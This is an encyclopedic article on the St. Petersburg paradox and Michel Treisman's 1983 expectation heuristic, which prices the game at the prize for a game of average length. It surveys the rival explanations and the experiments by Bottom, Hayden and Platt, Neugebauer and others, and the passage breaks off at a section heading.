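# Michel Treisman's psychological solution to the St. Petersburg paradox

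## The game and the usual explanations of its low price

The St. Petersburg paradox is a problem in probability and decision theory about a coin-tossing game. The game is worth more than any sum of money by the standard calculation, yet hardly anyone would pay more than a few dollars to play it. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have tried to explain this gap since the early eighteenth century. In 1983 the psychologist Michel Treisman proposed that people estimate how long the game will last and price it at the prize for a game of that length.

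In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until heads appears. Heads on the first toss pays $1, on the second $2, on the third $4, and so on, doubling with each tail. If heads first appears on toss n, the prize is 2ⁿ⁻¹ dollars, and the probability of winning it is 1/2ⁿ.

The expected payoff of a gamble is the sum of every possible prize multiplied by its probability. Here the first toss contributes half of $1, which is 50 cents. The second contributes a quarter of $2, again 50 cents, and the third an eighth of $4. Each doubling of the prize cancels a halving of the probability, so every toss adds the same amount:

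½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + … = ∞

The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected payoff is infinite. Someone who considered only the expected payoff would pay everything they owned to play once.

Yet half of all games pay $1, three quarters pay at most $2, and 31 in 32 pay $16 or less. The infinite expected value comes from prizes that almost nobody will ever see. The running sum reaches $20 only when it includes games of up to forty tosses, and heads on the fortieth toss pays about $550 billion with a probability of about one in 1.1 trillion.

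The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem on 9 September 1713, in a letter to his French colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort. Their exchange is available in English in Bernoulli's *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In his version, the player throws a die until a six appears and wins 1 coin if it comes on the first throw, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, 8 on the fourth and so on. He noticed that a player who misses on the first throw faces the same game with every prize doubled. If x is the value of the game, then x = (1 + 5 × 2x)/6, which gives the absurd answer of minus one quarter. Montmort agreed that the problem deserved study, but put it off for years and finally pleaded that he was "absent-minded and lazy". In 1728 Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin and remarked that no sensible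 person would give even 20 coins to play. The name came from *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, in English 1954), which Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy.

### Describing a price and justifying one

Discussions of the paradox tend to merge two questions. One belongs to psychology: why do people offer so little? The other concerns rationality: how much should a person offer? The correspondents of 1728 had already fallen out over this. Nicolaus Bernoulli complained that Cramer had shown why nobody ought to pay an infinite price but had missed the true reason why nobody does. Cramer answered that he had never meant to guess other people's motives and only wanted a reason that would persuade himself. (Nicolaus later raised a third question, what price would be fair between the two players, as a judge might set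 it.)

Why people bid low and whether they should are separate questions. If people bid low because they get the arithmetic wrong, the mistake explains their bids but doesn't justify them. A few philosophers think the infinite valuation is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports an argument by Alan Hájek and Harris Nover that starts from truncated games, which stop after a fixed number of tosses. A game that stops after ten tosses has an expected payoff of $5, and each further toss adds 50 cents. The full game is at least as good as every truncated game, so it is worth any finite price. Anyone who accepts this argument still has to explain why people won't pay that much.

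Treisman's proposal addresses the psychological question. Most of the older answers addressed both at once, or did not say which.

### Diminishing and bounded utility

Cramer suggested that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. If the satisfaction from a sum grows as its square root, 40 million coins give only twice as much satisfaction as 10 million. The expected satisfaction from the game is then ½√1 + ¼√2 + ⅛√4 + …, where each term is about 0.71 times the one before, and the series adds up to about 1.71. Squaring this converts it back into money, about 2.9 coins. This is the game's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a person values as much as the gamble.

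Daniel Bernoulli independently reached a similar theory, but he took the player's existing wealth into account. He assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the player already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. For a player who owns nothing, the game is worth exactly 2 ducats. For a player with 10 ducats it is worth about 3, with 100 about 4 and with 1,000 about 6. Once a player is fairly rich, each doubling of the fortune adds only about half a ducat to the game's value, so a player would need nearly 300 billion ducats to find the game worth 20.

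These prices are believable, and the solution was largely accepted for two centuries. But it depends on how fast the prizes grow. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger brought the paradox back by changing the prizes. In his game, as *Menger 1934 revisited* (Peters, 2011) describes it, a player with wealth W who first tosses heads on toss n receives W × exp(2ⁿ) − W. This multiplies the player's wealth by exp(2ⁿ). The logarithm of that factor is 2ⁿ, and multiplying it by the probability 1/2ⁿ gives 1. Each possible toss therefore adds one unit of utility, and the sum is infinite again. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives an example in round numbers, with prizes of $100, $10,000, $100 million and so on, the number of zeros doubling each time.

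The same method works against any utility function that rises without limit, since the prizes can always be made large enough to give the game infinite expected utility. Menger concluded that utility must be bounded, meaning that there is an upper limit to how much any prize can be worth to a person. Paul Samuelson called Menger's paper "a modern classic that stands above all criticism", and Kenneth Arrow also endorsed the bound. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many decision theorists have concluded from the paradox that unbounded utilities are irrational.

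Peters objects that the worst result in Menger's game, heads on the first toss, already pays more than six times the player's wealth, so a player who stakes everything risks nothing. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, rejects this criticism. Peters is right about the example, but Menger's conclusion still holds. If the game pays nothing unless the first twenty tosses all come up tails, and Menger's later prizes stay the same, the player has less than one chance in a million of winning anything. Expected logarithmic utility is still infinite at any price below the player's whole fortune.

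The better objection is that the bound lacks independent support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one defence, which appeals to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that, of three things ranked in order, some lottery between the best and the worst be exactly as good as the middle one. A prize of infinite value violates this, because any chance at all of winning it beats a sure $2, and no chance of it leaves the player with the worst option. But a person who takes the St. Petersburg game seriously may treat it as a reason to give up the axiom. Utility can also remain unbounded if the gambles are restricted instead. Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, cite Arrow's result that any utility function with diminishing returns gives a finite value to gambles with a finite expected payoff. Seidl (2012),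 in *The Petersburg Paradox*, by contrast, treats the rival solutions as disguised attempts to give the bound the behavioural grounding it lacks.

Cramer had proposed a bound two centuries before Menger. He wrote that the enormous sums that make the expectation infinite would please him no more than 10 or 20 million coins. For ease of calculation he set the limit at 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. The first 24 tosses then contribute ½ each, for a total of 12, and all later tosses together contribute ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, so the game is worth 13 coins. He admitted that the assumption was not quite right, since 100 million coins give more pleasure than 10 million, and he thought his square-root rule came closer to what people would pay.

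The cap adequately justifies refusing a ruinous price, but it is a poor description of how people value the game. Each halving of the cap lowers the game's value by only 50 cents, so to bring it down to $2 we would have to suppose that a person cares nothing for any money beyond the first $4. Bernoulli's logarithm has a milder version of this problem, because it gives a player with a fortune of $100,000 a price above $9, which is more than most participants in later experiments bid.

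### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli thought that both utility theories missed the real reason people refuse to pay 20 coins. He told Cramer that they refuse because they are practically certain to lose money. They treat the small chance of a great win as no chance, and do not consider the satisfaction they might get from millions. He tried to derive a price from this. If a sensible person regards winning 20 coins or more as impossible, only the prizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 coins might seem to count, and the game is worth 2 coins. In 1732 he also included the prize of 16, which sets probabilities of 1/64 and below to zero and gives a value of 2½.

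As he saw himself, it is hard to justify drawing the line at any particular point, because nobody can say why a chance of 1/100 should count as nothing if one of 1/99 does not. His own line was also somewhat circular, since he inferred what people ignore from the price they refuse to pay. The French naturalist Buffon looked for an outside standard. He observed in 1777 that a healthy man of 56 gives no thought to dying within the next day, although the mortality tables put the odds at about 1 in 10,000. Ignoring chances that small in the coin game leaves thirteen tosses and a price of $6.50. For money Buffon preferred a line near 1/1,000, as Neugebauer (2010) relates in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*. He also had a child play the game 2,048 times. The average prize was 4.9, and he settled on about 5 as a fair fee. Daniel Bernoulli wanted a stricter limit of 1/100,000, which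 would give $8. The exact line has little effect on the price, since the limits of 1/64 and 1/100,000 differ more than a thousandfold but the prices differ by only $5.50.

The proposal faces a well-known objection if it is taken as advice. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so a person who ignored every outcome that unlikely would have to ignore all of them, though one is bound to occur. Buffon also inferred what people should ignore from what they do ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a modern defence by the philosopher Nicholas Smith, who argues that no norm of choice can demand infinite precision. He concludes that each decision has some probability threshold below which an agent may ignore outcomes, and that this threshold can differ between decisions. An agent therefore can't use a single fixed threshold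 to dismiss half a million separate one-in-a-million risks. The entry replies that Smith's principle only permits agents to ignore unlikely outcomes, so a player who counted every outcome and paid a fortune to play would break no rule.

Nicolaus Bernoulli's claim about psychology could still be true, because people may well ignore small chances whether or not they should. If they do, the probability below which they ignore a chance has to be measured.

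Cumulative prospect theory, the influential account of choice under risk that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, instead holds that people overweight small probabilities. Blavatskyy shows in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?* that, with the usual parameters, this overweighting more than offsets the diminishing value of money, so the theory predicts that people would pay any price to play. The game has a finite value under the theory only if the exponent of utility is smaller than that of the probability weights, but Tversky and Kahneman put them at 0.88 and 0.61 respectively.

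### The finite bank

A more practical reply is that nobody can really offer the game. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offers it a liar, since no bank is indefinitely large. In the nineteenth century, Siméon-Denis Poisson had already calculated that the game is worth about N/2 coins against a bank that holds 2ᴺ coins. If the bank pays out all it has when a prize exceeds its funds, the game is worth about $16 when the bank has a billion dollars and about $21 when it has a trillion.

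Defenders of the paradox have suggested ways the bank could cover even the largest prizes. Joseph Bertrand proposed paying in grains of sand or atoms of hydrogen, but Samuelson replied that the doubling prizes would exceed any real resource, however small the unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every actual prize is finite, so the bank only has to raise the money once the coin has determined the amount, and a central bank could issue a blank cheque. Jeffrey replied that inflation would wipe out the value of the largest prizes. The entry then considers prizes in some other good, such as days in heaven, whose value need not shrink as they accumulate. It also reports an argument by Hájek and Michael Smithson that doubt about the bank does not resolve the paradox, because even a tiny probability that the offer is genuine, multiplied by an infinite expectation, is still infinite.

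That last argument concerns only what a rational person should pay. A limit on the bank's funds still gives too high a price to explain what people actually pay. A player who was sure that the house had exactly a billion dollars would have reason to pay almost $16, and few people offer close to that.

Cramer, Daniel Bernoulli and Menger revised the value of the prizes. Nicolaus Bernoulli and Buffon revised the probabilities, and Tversky and Kahneman revised them in the opposite direction. Poisson revised the terms of the game. All of them then multiplied the value of each outcome by its weight and added up the results. Treisman kept the prizes, probabilities and rules but replaced the sum. On his account, which later authors call the expectation heuristic, people average the number of tosses and then find the single prize for that average.

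## How the expectation heuristic produces a low price

The following description of Treisman's 1983 proposal comes from later authors who surveyed or tested it, chiefly Neugebauer.

A person who uses the expectation heuristic first estimates how long the game will last, which is two tosses on average. Heads on the second toss pays $2, and the person takes this as the value of the whole game. The person does not consider the later prizes, so their unlimited growth does not affect this value.

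A short argument gives the average length. Call it L. Every game has a first toss, and half the time it comes up heads and the game is over. Otherwise the player is back at the start, with another L tosses to expect. So L = 1 + ½L, which makes L equal to 2. Adding up the possible lengths, each multiplied by its probability, gives the same answer:

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2

Nicolaus Bernoulli reasoned this way about the value of his die game and got minus one quarter. For the value of the coin game, the method gives x = ½ + x, which no finite number satisfies. The method works for the length of the game because a tail adds only one toss, whereas a tail doubles every prize still to come.

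As Neugebauer points out, the sum that gives the expected length is also the expected payoff of a game that pays $1 per toss. Nicolaus had sent Montmort a die version of that game, which pays one coin per throw until a six appears and is worth six coins. It came just before the problem that became the paradox, in the same letter of 1713. He found it curious that one game had a small, definite value and the other did not, although a large prize requires a very long run in both. A person who uses Treisman's shortcut solves the easy problem and then uses the answer to find a price for the hard one.

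Some descriptions of the heuristic refer instead to the toss on which heads is most likely to appear. That is the first toss, where half of all games end, and it would give a price of $1. The usual figure of $2 requires the average length of a game, which Neugebauer's survey uses.

Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989), in *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, call Treisman's shortcut the expectation heuristic. Neugebauer calls it the expectancy heuristic and uses "expectation heuristic" for a calculation of Buffon's. Buffon supposed that of 2,048 games exactly half would end on the first toss, a quarter on the second and so on, which gives an average prize of about 5.5 coins. His figure rises by half a coin each time the number of games doubles. Treisman's figure stays the same because the average game lasts two tosses however many games a person plays.

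### The average prize and the prize at the average

Let f(n) stand for the prize when heads first appears on toss n, and E for an average over all possible games. The standard calculation finds E[f(n)], the average of the prizes, which is infinite. The heuristic finds f(E[n]), the prize at the average length:

f(E[n]) = f(2) = 2²⁻¹ = $2

The prize for a game of average length is smaller than the average prize because each extra toss doubles the prize, so a longer game raises the average by more than an equally shorter one lowers it. Suppose a game is equally likely to last one toss or three, with the usual prizes of $1 and $4. The average length is two tosses, which pays $2, but the average prize is $2.50. If the game is instead equally likely to last one toss or nine, the average length is five tosses, which pays $16, while the average prize is $128.50.

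By Jensen's inequality, f(E[n]) is never greater than E[f(n)] if each further toss adds at least as much to the prize as the toss before it. In the full St. Petersburg game, the difference between the two is infinite.

The prize for the average number of tosses equals the average prize when each extra toss adds the same amount. Similarly, a plumber who charges $50 an hour and averages two hours a job sends an average bill of $100, however much the length of the jobs varies. The shortcut gives the right answer for wages, fares and most other things that people pay for by the unit, which may be why it comes naturally, if it does. It gives the wrong answer when the rate rises with the number of units.

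The low price also depends on the coin having only two sides. Bottom and colleagues extended the heuristic to "coins" with any number of sides. Nicolaus's original game, played with a die, lasts six throws on average, and a six on the sixth throw pays 32 coins. The heuristic therefore gives a price of 32, although three games in five pay 16 or less and the median prize is 8. With a coin, as Neugebauer notes, the average length and the median give nearly the same price, so it is hard to tell from bids for the ordinary game which of them people use.

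### Why Bernoulli's logarithm gives the same answer

Daniel Bernoulli's theory also gives a price of exactly 2 for a player who owns nothing else. The two prices match because, on Bernoulli's scale, every doubling of the prize adds the same amount of utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the step from $2 to $4 adds as much as the step from $512 to $1,024. Each tail doubles the prize, so utility rises evenly with the number of tosses, just as the plumber's bill rises with the hours. The average utility therefore equals the utility of a game of average length.

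The base-2 logarithm of the prize is n − 1. Its average is E[n] − 1 = 1, which is the logarithm of $2. The match does not depend on the opening prize. The encyclopedia uses a version that starts at $2. The logarithm then gives a price of $4, which is also the prize on the second toss.

Both accounts are consistent with a bid of $2, but they attribute very different thoughts to the player. Bernoulli's player considers every prize and cares less about each extra ducat as the total grows. Treisman's player may care equally about every dollar but averages the wrong quantity.

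Bernoulli's price and the heuristic's price differ once the player has money, because Bernoulli's rises with the player's fortune while the heuristic's stays at $2. They also differ if the prizes no longer double exactly. With $5 added to every prize, the heuristic gives $7, while Bernoulli's logarithm gives about $7.73 for a player with no other wealth.

### Prizes that grow faster

The two accounts give much more different prices for games like Menger's, in which expected logarithmic utility is infinite. Peters discusses a simpler game of this kind, which Menger himself did not propose, where heads on toss n pays e^(2ⁿ) dollars. The first prize is $7.39, the second $54.60, the third about $2,981 and the fourth almost $8.9 million. Expected logarithmic utility is again infinite, but the shortcut gives e⁴, or $54.60.

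Peters argues that the infinite sum still does not mean that a logarithmic player should pay any price, however high, because the utility lost by paying also becomes infinite as the player approaches ruin. By his calculation, the player should refuse any price that could leave them with nothing, which in this game means any price of at least their whole wealth plus the $7.39 they are sure to win. A player with $1,000 would therefore pay anything less than $1,007.39, about eighteen times the price that the shortcut gives.

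Treisman's account avoids the infinite result without any upper limit on utility. If people consider only the prize at toss two, the price is finite under any schedule of prizes. Menger thought an upper limit was necessary, but he was assuming that people average over the outcomes.

The heuristic's price can be finite but still implausible. One play in eight of this game pays $8.9 million or more, and hardly anyone who understood that would refuse to bid above $54.60. In Menger's own game, which scales the prizes to the player's wealth, the price is instead too high. The second prize is almost 54 times everything the player owns, so the heuristic gives a price far beyond the player's means, even though the game returns only about six times their wealth half the time.

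The infinite price can also return if the game lasts longer on average. Suppose a player draws from a bag containing one red ball and one white ball until the red one appears, putting back each white ball drawn and adding another white one. The chance that the first draw is white is ½, the chance that the first two are white is ⅓, the chance that the first three are white is ¼, and so on. Half of these games end on the first draw, and the red ball is certain to appear eventually, yet the average number of draws is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which is infinite. Someone who priced this game by its average length would give it an infinite price even if it paid only $1 per draw. The heuristic gives a low price for the St. Petersburg game partly because a fair coin keeps the average length small.

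### Bad prices

A rule that considers one prize can go badly wrong about the others. Take a game that pays $1 for heads on the first toss, $2 for heads on the second, and $4 if heads comes on the third toss or later. The expected payoff is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 4 = $2

and the shortcut also gives $2. Now replace the $4 with $1,000,000. The expected payoff rises to $250,001. The coin is the same, the average length is still two tosses, and the prize on the second toss is still $2, so the shortcut again gives $2. A person who followed it would sell a one-in-four chance of a million dollars for the price of a cup of coffee.

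The rule can also give too high a price. Suppose the game pays $1 if the first head comes on the first toss and $2 if it comes later. The rule still gives a price of $2, so a player who pays it loses $1 half the time and breaks even otherwise. Because the prizes stop growing, Jensen's inequality no longer guarantees that the rule's price is at most the expected payout.

These are serious defects in a rule for choosing. A reasonable rule should give a higher price to a game that is never worse than another and sometimes much better, and should not price a gamble at its top prize when the gamble often pays less.

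### One spin instead of many tosses

The shortcut also requires something to count, such as tosses. Neugebauer observes that a single random draw could replace the series of tosses, which answers the old worry that the game might never end. The draw could be a spin of a wheel on which half the rim pays $1, a quarter pays $2, an eighth pays $4 and so on. The prizes and probabilities match those of the St. Petersburg game, so the expected payoff is also infinite, but there are no tosses to count. A person could number the slices and average the numbers, which would again give 2, but would have no obvious reason to do so. Treisman's account therefore gives no price for the wheel. If people also offered about $2 for it, they would probably be using some other method, and perhaps using it for the coin game too.

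Kaivanto and Kroll (2014), in *Alternation Bias and Reduction in St. Petersburg Gambles*, made a comparison of this kind with 73 students in Karlsruhe. One version was a coin game limited to six tosses, with prizes from €2 to €128 for six tails in a row. In the other, one draw from an urn of 64 numbered balls decided the prize. Thirty-two balls paid €2, sixteen paid €4 and so on, up to one ball that paid €128. For both versions, the students saw a table of every outcome with its probability and prize, so they did not have to calculate the chances.

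The median certainty equivalent was €8 for the urn, exactly the expected payoff, and €6 for the coin. In a second experiment, 36 of 40 students preferred the urn to the coin, and 19 still took it when the coin version came with an extra €1. The prizes and probabilities are identical in the two versions, so Bernoulli's theory cannot explain this, nor can any other theory that considers only those.

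The result gives Treisman some support, since people offered less when they had tosses to think about. But the six-toss game lasts 1.97 tosses on average, so the shortcut gives a price just under €4, well below the median of €6. The sure sums ranged from €1 to €15 and may have raised or lowered the answers, though they can hardly explain the difference between the coin and the urn.

Kaivanto and Kroll explain the difference by alternation bias, the tendency to expect a coin to switch sides more often than it does. Someone who believes that heads follows tails about 58 percent of the time will underestimate how often long runs of tails occur, and will calculate an expected payoff of €6 for the coin version, which is the median answer. This calculation is an ordinary average of the prizes with one mistaken belief about coins, and that belief does not affect the urn version. Alternation bias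 therefore fits the figures better than the expectation heuristic does, at least for this experiment.

### Whether the failures matter for a theory of behaviour

The heuristic cannot be a general account of how people price coin games, because it predicts that they would value the million-dollar game at $2, and nobody would. If people did value it that way, the fact that $2 is a bad price would be no objection, since Treisman was trying to explain what people do, and a theory of a mistake is bound to predict some bad prices.

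A defender can reply that people use the average length only when they cannot see how to do the full calculation. The million-dollar game has three prizes, and anyone can see that a quarter of the plays make the winner rich. The St. Petersburg game has infinitely many prizes and cannot be summarized so easily, so a person who wants a number quickly may judge it by a game of average length. This is plausible, since people may use different methods for easy and hard gambles.

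This reply makes the theory untestable unless it specifies in advance which games are hard enough, because a supporter can otherwise dismiss every high bid as a case in which people did not use the shortcut. The game with prizes of e^(2ⁿ) dollars is also a problem for the reply, since it has the same coin and the same endless list of prizes, yet $54.60 still seems far too low a price. Perhaps people notice a prize of $8.9 million on the fourth toss more than they notice one of $8. If so, they are attending to the size of the later prizes and the chance of winning them, and Treisman's account was meant to work without assuming that they do.

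A narrower version is consistent with these examples: people price the ordinary St. Petersburg game, and others close to it, by the prize at the average length. This version still makes definite predictions. If every prize doubles, the price should double from $2 to $4. If the game stops after ten tosses, the price should hardly change, because the average length falls only from 2 to 1.998, even though the expected payoff drops from infinity to $5.

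## What experiments found when they tested the heuristic

Bottom and colleagues tested Treisman's shortcut by changing the prizes and comparing people's bids with its predictions. They recruited students as well as professionals in statistics, economics and management science. According to Neugebauer, each participant wrote sealed bids for four versions of the game in an imaginary auction, and nobody paid or won anything. The first version paid $2, $4, $8 and so on. The second added $5 to every prize, the third added $10, and the fourth doubled every prize.

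| Game | First three prizes | Expectation heuristic | Bernoulli's logarithm, no other wealth | Expected payoff from the first 14 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $2, $4, $8 | $4 | $4 | $14 |
| $5 added | $7, $9, $13 | $9 | $9.97 | $19 |
| $10 added | $12, $14, $18 | $14 | $15.47 | $24 |
| Doubled | $4, $8, $16 | $8 | $8 | $28 |

The last column gives the price for someone who ignores very small chances. Bottom and colleagues represented this by ending the sum after 14 tosses.

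Students and professionals both bid in line with the heuristic. Their bids are strong evidence against the 14-toss sum, which gives three and a half times the heuristic's price for the basic and doubled games. They are weaker evidence against Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, which gives the same price as the heuristic for two of the games and comes within $1.50 of it for the others. But Bernoulli's prices here assume that the player owns nothing else. For a player with $2,000, logarithmic utility makes the basic game worth about $12.

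Bottom and colleagues also asked which games people preferred. Under the heuristic, the game with $10 added ranks first and the doubled game ranks third. Novices' preferences still followed the heuristic, but a plurality of the experts seemed to use another strategy, so some experts bid more for one game but preferred another.

Experts could have produced such a reversal by adding up the expected payoff toss by toss. The game with $10 added is ahead for the first nine tosses. The doubled game overtakes it on the tenth and then gains another dollar with every toss. Someone who noticed this would prefer the doubled game but still have no price to write down, because both sums are infinite. If so, the heuristic describes how people come up with a price when asked for one, and they may compare games differently.

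### Refusing a likely loss

The psychologist Lola Lopes suggested another reason for the low bids, according to Neugebauer, who draws on a paper by Bottom and colleagues. People may refuse any fee that gives them a large chance of losing part of it. If they accept at most an even chance of a loss, the most they will pay for the standard game is $2. A player who pays $2 loses money only if the first toss is heads, which happens half the time. A player who pays a cent more also loses if heads first comes on the second toss, which raises the chance of a loss to three quarters.

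By the same reasoning, the highest fee in each of Bottom and colleagues' games is the second prize: $4, $9, $14 and $8. The heuristic gives the same prices, so it is impossible to tell from the bids which account is right. Lopes's player considers the chance of a loss and does not need to know how long an average game lasts.

Nicolaus Bernoulli's die game would distinguish the heuristic from Lopes's rule. The heuristic gives a price of 32 coins. Lopes's rule gives a price of 8, because a player who pays 8 coins has a 42 percent chance of losing money, and one who pays any more has at least a 52 percent chance.

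### The median heuristic

Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, proposed that people value the game at its median prize. Half of all games pay $1 and the rest pay $2 or more, so any amount between $1 and $2 is a median. The convention is to use the midpoint, $1.50.

They first tested this with real money. A week in advance, twenty students at Duke University received $5 or $10, so that the money would feel like their own by the time they bid. The experimenter then wrote a price on a folded piece of paper. If a student's bid was higher than the price, the student paid the price and played the game; otherwise, the student didn't play. Students therefore did best by bidding what the game was worth to them. The median bid was $1.75.

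This procedure could hardly distinguish a bid of $1.75 from one of $2. Hayden and Platt took the price from the game's prizes and added or subtracted a cent, so it could be $1.01 or $1.99 but nothing in between. A bid of $1.75 therefore had the same consequences as one of $1.25. Its consequences differed from those of a $2 bid only if the price was $1.99, which had a probability of one in eight.

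Another 220 people made hypothetical bids. Most were *New York Times* readers who had volunteered for surveys, and the rest were psychology students. Their median bid was $1.50, but only seven people bid that amount. Sixty-eight bid $1, 43 bid $2, and 56 bid more, including one who bid $50,000. Hayden and Platt think the peaks at $1 and $2 fit the median heuristic better than Treisman's rule. They do, but the heuristic predicts a range from $1 to $2, which is easier to match than the single figure Treisman's rule predicts. Both rules fail for the 40 people who offered less than $1 or refused to play, since every game pays at least $1.

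Participants could also explain their bids, and they left 254 comments across all the questions. Hayden and Platt put 105 of them, or 41 percent, in a category for the median or the chance of a given outcome. Only eight mentioned anything like diminishing utility, and another eight doubted that the house would pay. Not all of the comments in the large category support the median. In the published example, a participant bid $8 because that gave a 12.5 percent chance of at least breaking even. This participant was weighing the chance of a loss, as Lopes suggested, but accepted a much larger one than her rule allows. No category covered the expected number of tosses, so a comment that followed Treisman's reasoning could not have been counted as support for his proposal.

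### Changing the opening prize and repeating the game

Hayden and Platt also varied the opening prize, using 1 cent, 50 cents, $1 and $4. Treisman's rule predicts bids of twice the opening prize, and the median heuristic predicts bids of about one and a half times. Bids stayed close to the median heuristic's prediction in every case. This is a problem for a theory in which people care less about each extra dollar as the sums grow, because such people should bid more relative to the opening prize when the stakes are tiny.

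The questionnaire contained two games that would have distinguished the rules more clearly, but the published results cover neither. Hayden and Platt's *Supplement to "The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg Paradox"* includes the full questionnaire. In one game the prize quadrupled with each tail, so Treisman's rule gives $4 and the median is $2.50. In the other the prize rose by $5 with each tail, from $1 to $6 to $11, so Treisman's rule gives $6 and the median is $3.50.

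Hayden and Platt asked people to price 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 plays, and the amount offered per game rose with each increase. Treisman's rule does not predict this, since it values every game at $2. The median payoff per game does rise with the number of games, because a longer series is more likely to include a very large prize that raises its average. Mattalia (2025), in *The Saint Petersburg Paradox and Its Solution*, cites a computer simulation of 22,528 games with an average prize of 7.23, compared with 4.9 in Buffon's shorter series.

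This is the best evidence for the median over Treisman's rule, though it has weaknesses. The same people answered all four questions in a row and were told with each new question that only the number of repetitions had changed, which may have prompted them to change their bids. They were also asked what they would pay for "it" without being told whether this meant one game or the whole series. Hardly anyone can work out the median average of 1,000 games in their head, so participants may just have thought that a big win was more likely with more attempts.

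Rising bids are consistent with Bernoulli's theory, at least for a poor player, so Hayden and Platt are wrong that diminishing utility must predict the opposite. For a player with no other wealth, Bernoulli's logarithm values one game at $2 but two games together at about $4.82, or $2.41 each. The pair is less risky than a single game at double stakes because a good result in one game can make up for a bad result in the other.

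### Stopping the game early

An experimenter can actually pay the largest prize in a truncated game. Each toss takes place only if all the earlier ones came up tails, so the average length of a game that stops after N tosses is

1 + ½ + ¼ + … + 1/2ᴺ⁻¹ = 2 − 2¹⁻ᴺ

The expected number of tosses is 1.75 in a game limited to three tosses and 1.94 in a game limited to five. If the prize formula also applies between whole tosses, Treisman's price is $1.68 for a limit of three, $1.92 for five and just under $2 for ten, so it hardly changes beyond five tosses.

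Hayden and Platt capped the game at 3, 5, 8, 10 or 15 tosses and also paid a prize if every toss came up tails. The expected payoff rose from $2.50 in the shortest game to $8.50 in the longest, but the median bid was always $1.50 or $2. Both Treisman's rule and the median heuristic predict roughly these bids.

Neugebauer ran three studies. In the first, 137 economics students in Hannover bid their own money in auctions where the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid and then played the game. The maximum prize varied between groups. He later surveyed 361 people face to face in the university canteen, and colleagues in Granada held auctions with 232 students there. The table gives the median bids, with Treisman's price for comparison.

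| Largest prize | Maximum tosses | Treisman's price | Hannover auctions | Canteen survey | Granada auctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 4 | €1.83 | | €1.00 | |
| €16 | 4 | €1.83 | | €2.00 | €1.10 |
| €32 | 5 | €1.92 | | €3.00 | €1.58 |
| €50 or €64 | 6 | €1.96 | | €3.00 | €1.50 |
| €100 or €128 | 7 | €1.98 | | €3.00 | €1.94 |
| €250 | 8 | €1.99 | €1.50 or €1.85 | | |
| €1,000 or €1,024 | 10 | €2.00 | €2.01 | €3.00 | €2.00 |
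| €10,000 | 14 | €2.00 | €2.00 | | |
| No limit | none | €2.00 | €1.85 or €1.50 | | |

(Neugebauer's tables disagree about which of the Hannover groups bid €1.50 and which €1.85.)

In the canteen and in Granada, people bid significantly more when the largest prize was €32 than when it was €16. Longer games with prizes above €32 did not raise bids significantly further. Neugebauer concludes that people ignore chances smaller than 1/32, as Nicolaus Bernoulli had thought. He also argues that the results indirectly reject Treisman's heuristic, which gives the same price whatever the largest prize.

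The long games do not support that argument. Bids stayed roughly level from €32 upwards, as Treisman's rule predicts, and in Hannover the medians for the €1,000 and €10,000 games were almost exactly €2. His rule also explains why the auction bids were so low. A person who ignored only the chances below 1/32 would still value the five-toss game at its full expected payoff of €3.50, more than twice the median bid in Granada. Neugebauer accepts that diminishing utility or a dislike of losses must also play a part.

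The short games are a problem for Treisman's heuristic. Its price rises by only 8 cents between the €16 and €32 games, while the median bid rose by 48 cents in Granada and by €1 in the canteen. The €10 and €16 games are even harder to explain. They have the same number of tosses and differ only in the prize for four tails in a row, so the heuristic gives them the same price, but the median offer in the canteen doubled from €1 to €2.

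That increase is also too large for most other theories, since the extra €6 comes up in only one game in 16 on average and adds 37.5 cents to the expected payoff. People may have rounded to whole euros, and the values they gave the interviewers poorly predicted what they would pay. Of the 99 people who valued the game at €5 or more, only 19 bought it when the interviewers offered it at €5.

In the games with a largest prize of at least €32, offers in the canteen also rose with income, by about 75 cents for each step up Neugebauer's eight-step scale. Bernoulli's theory predicts such an increase, but Treisman's does not. Bids varied even more with the kind of student, too much for any single price to describe all the groups. Nine MBA students in Rome had a median bid of €6 for a game with a €100 limit, while eleven first-year master's students there bid €1 for the unlimited game. In an earlier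 Hannover session, the median bids of first-year students were below the €1 that every game pays.

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) offered the game to 28 large language models. With prizes starting at $2, the median bid for the full game was $10 or $20, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the answers. When the game stopped after 20 tosses, at least 25 of the 28 models bid its expected payoff of $21. Truncated games are therefore a useful test, because a modest bid for the endless game can come from a bidder who adds up the prizes whenever the sum is finite. Hayden and Platt's participants evidently did not add up the prizes, since their median bid for a game worth $8.50 was no more than $2.

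### Imagining a single game

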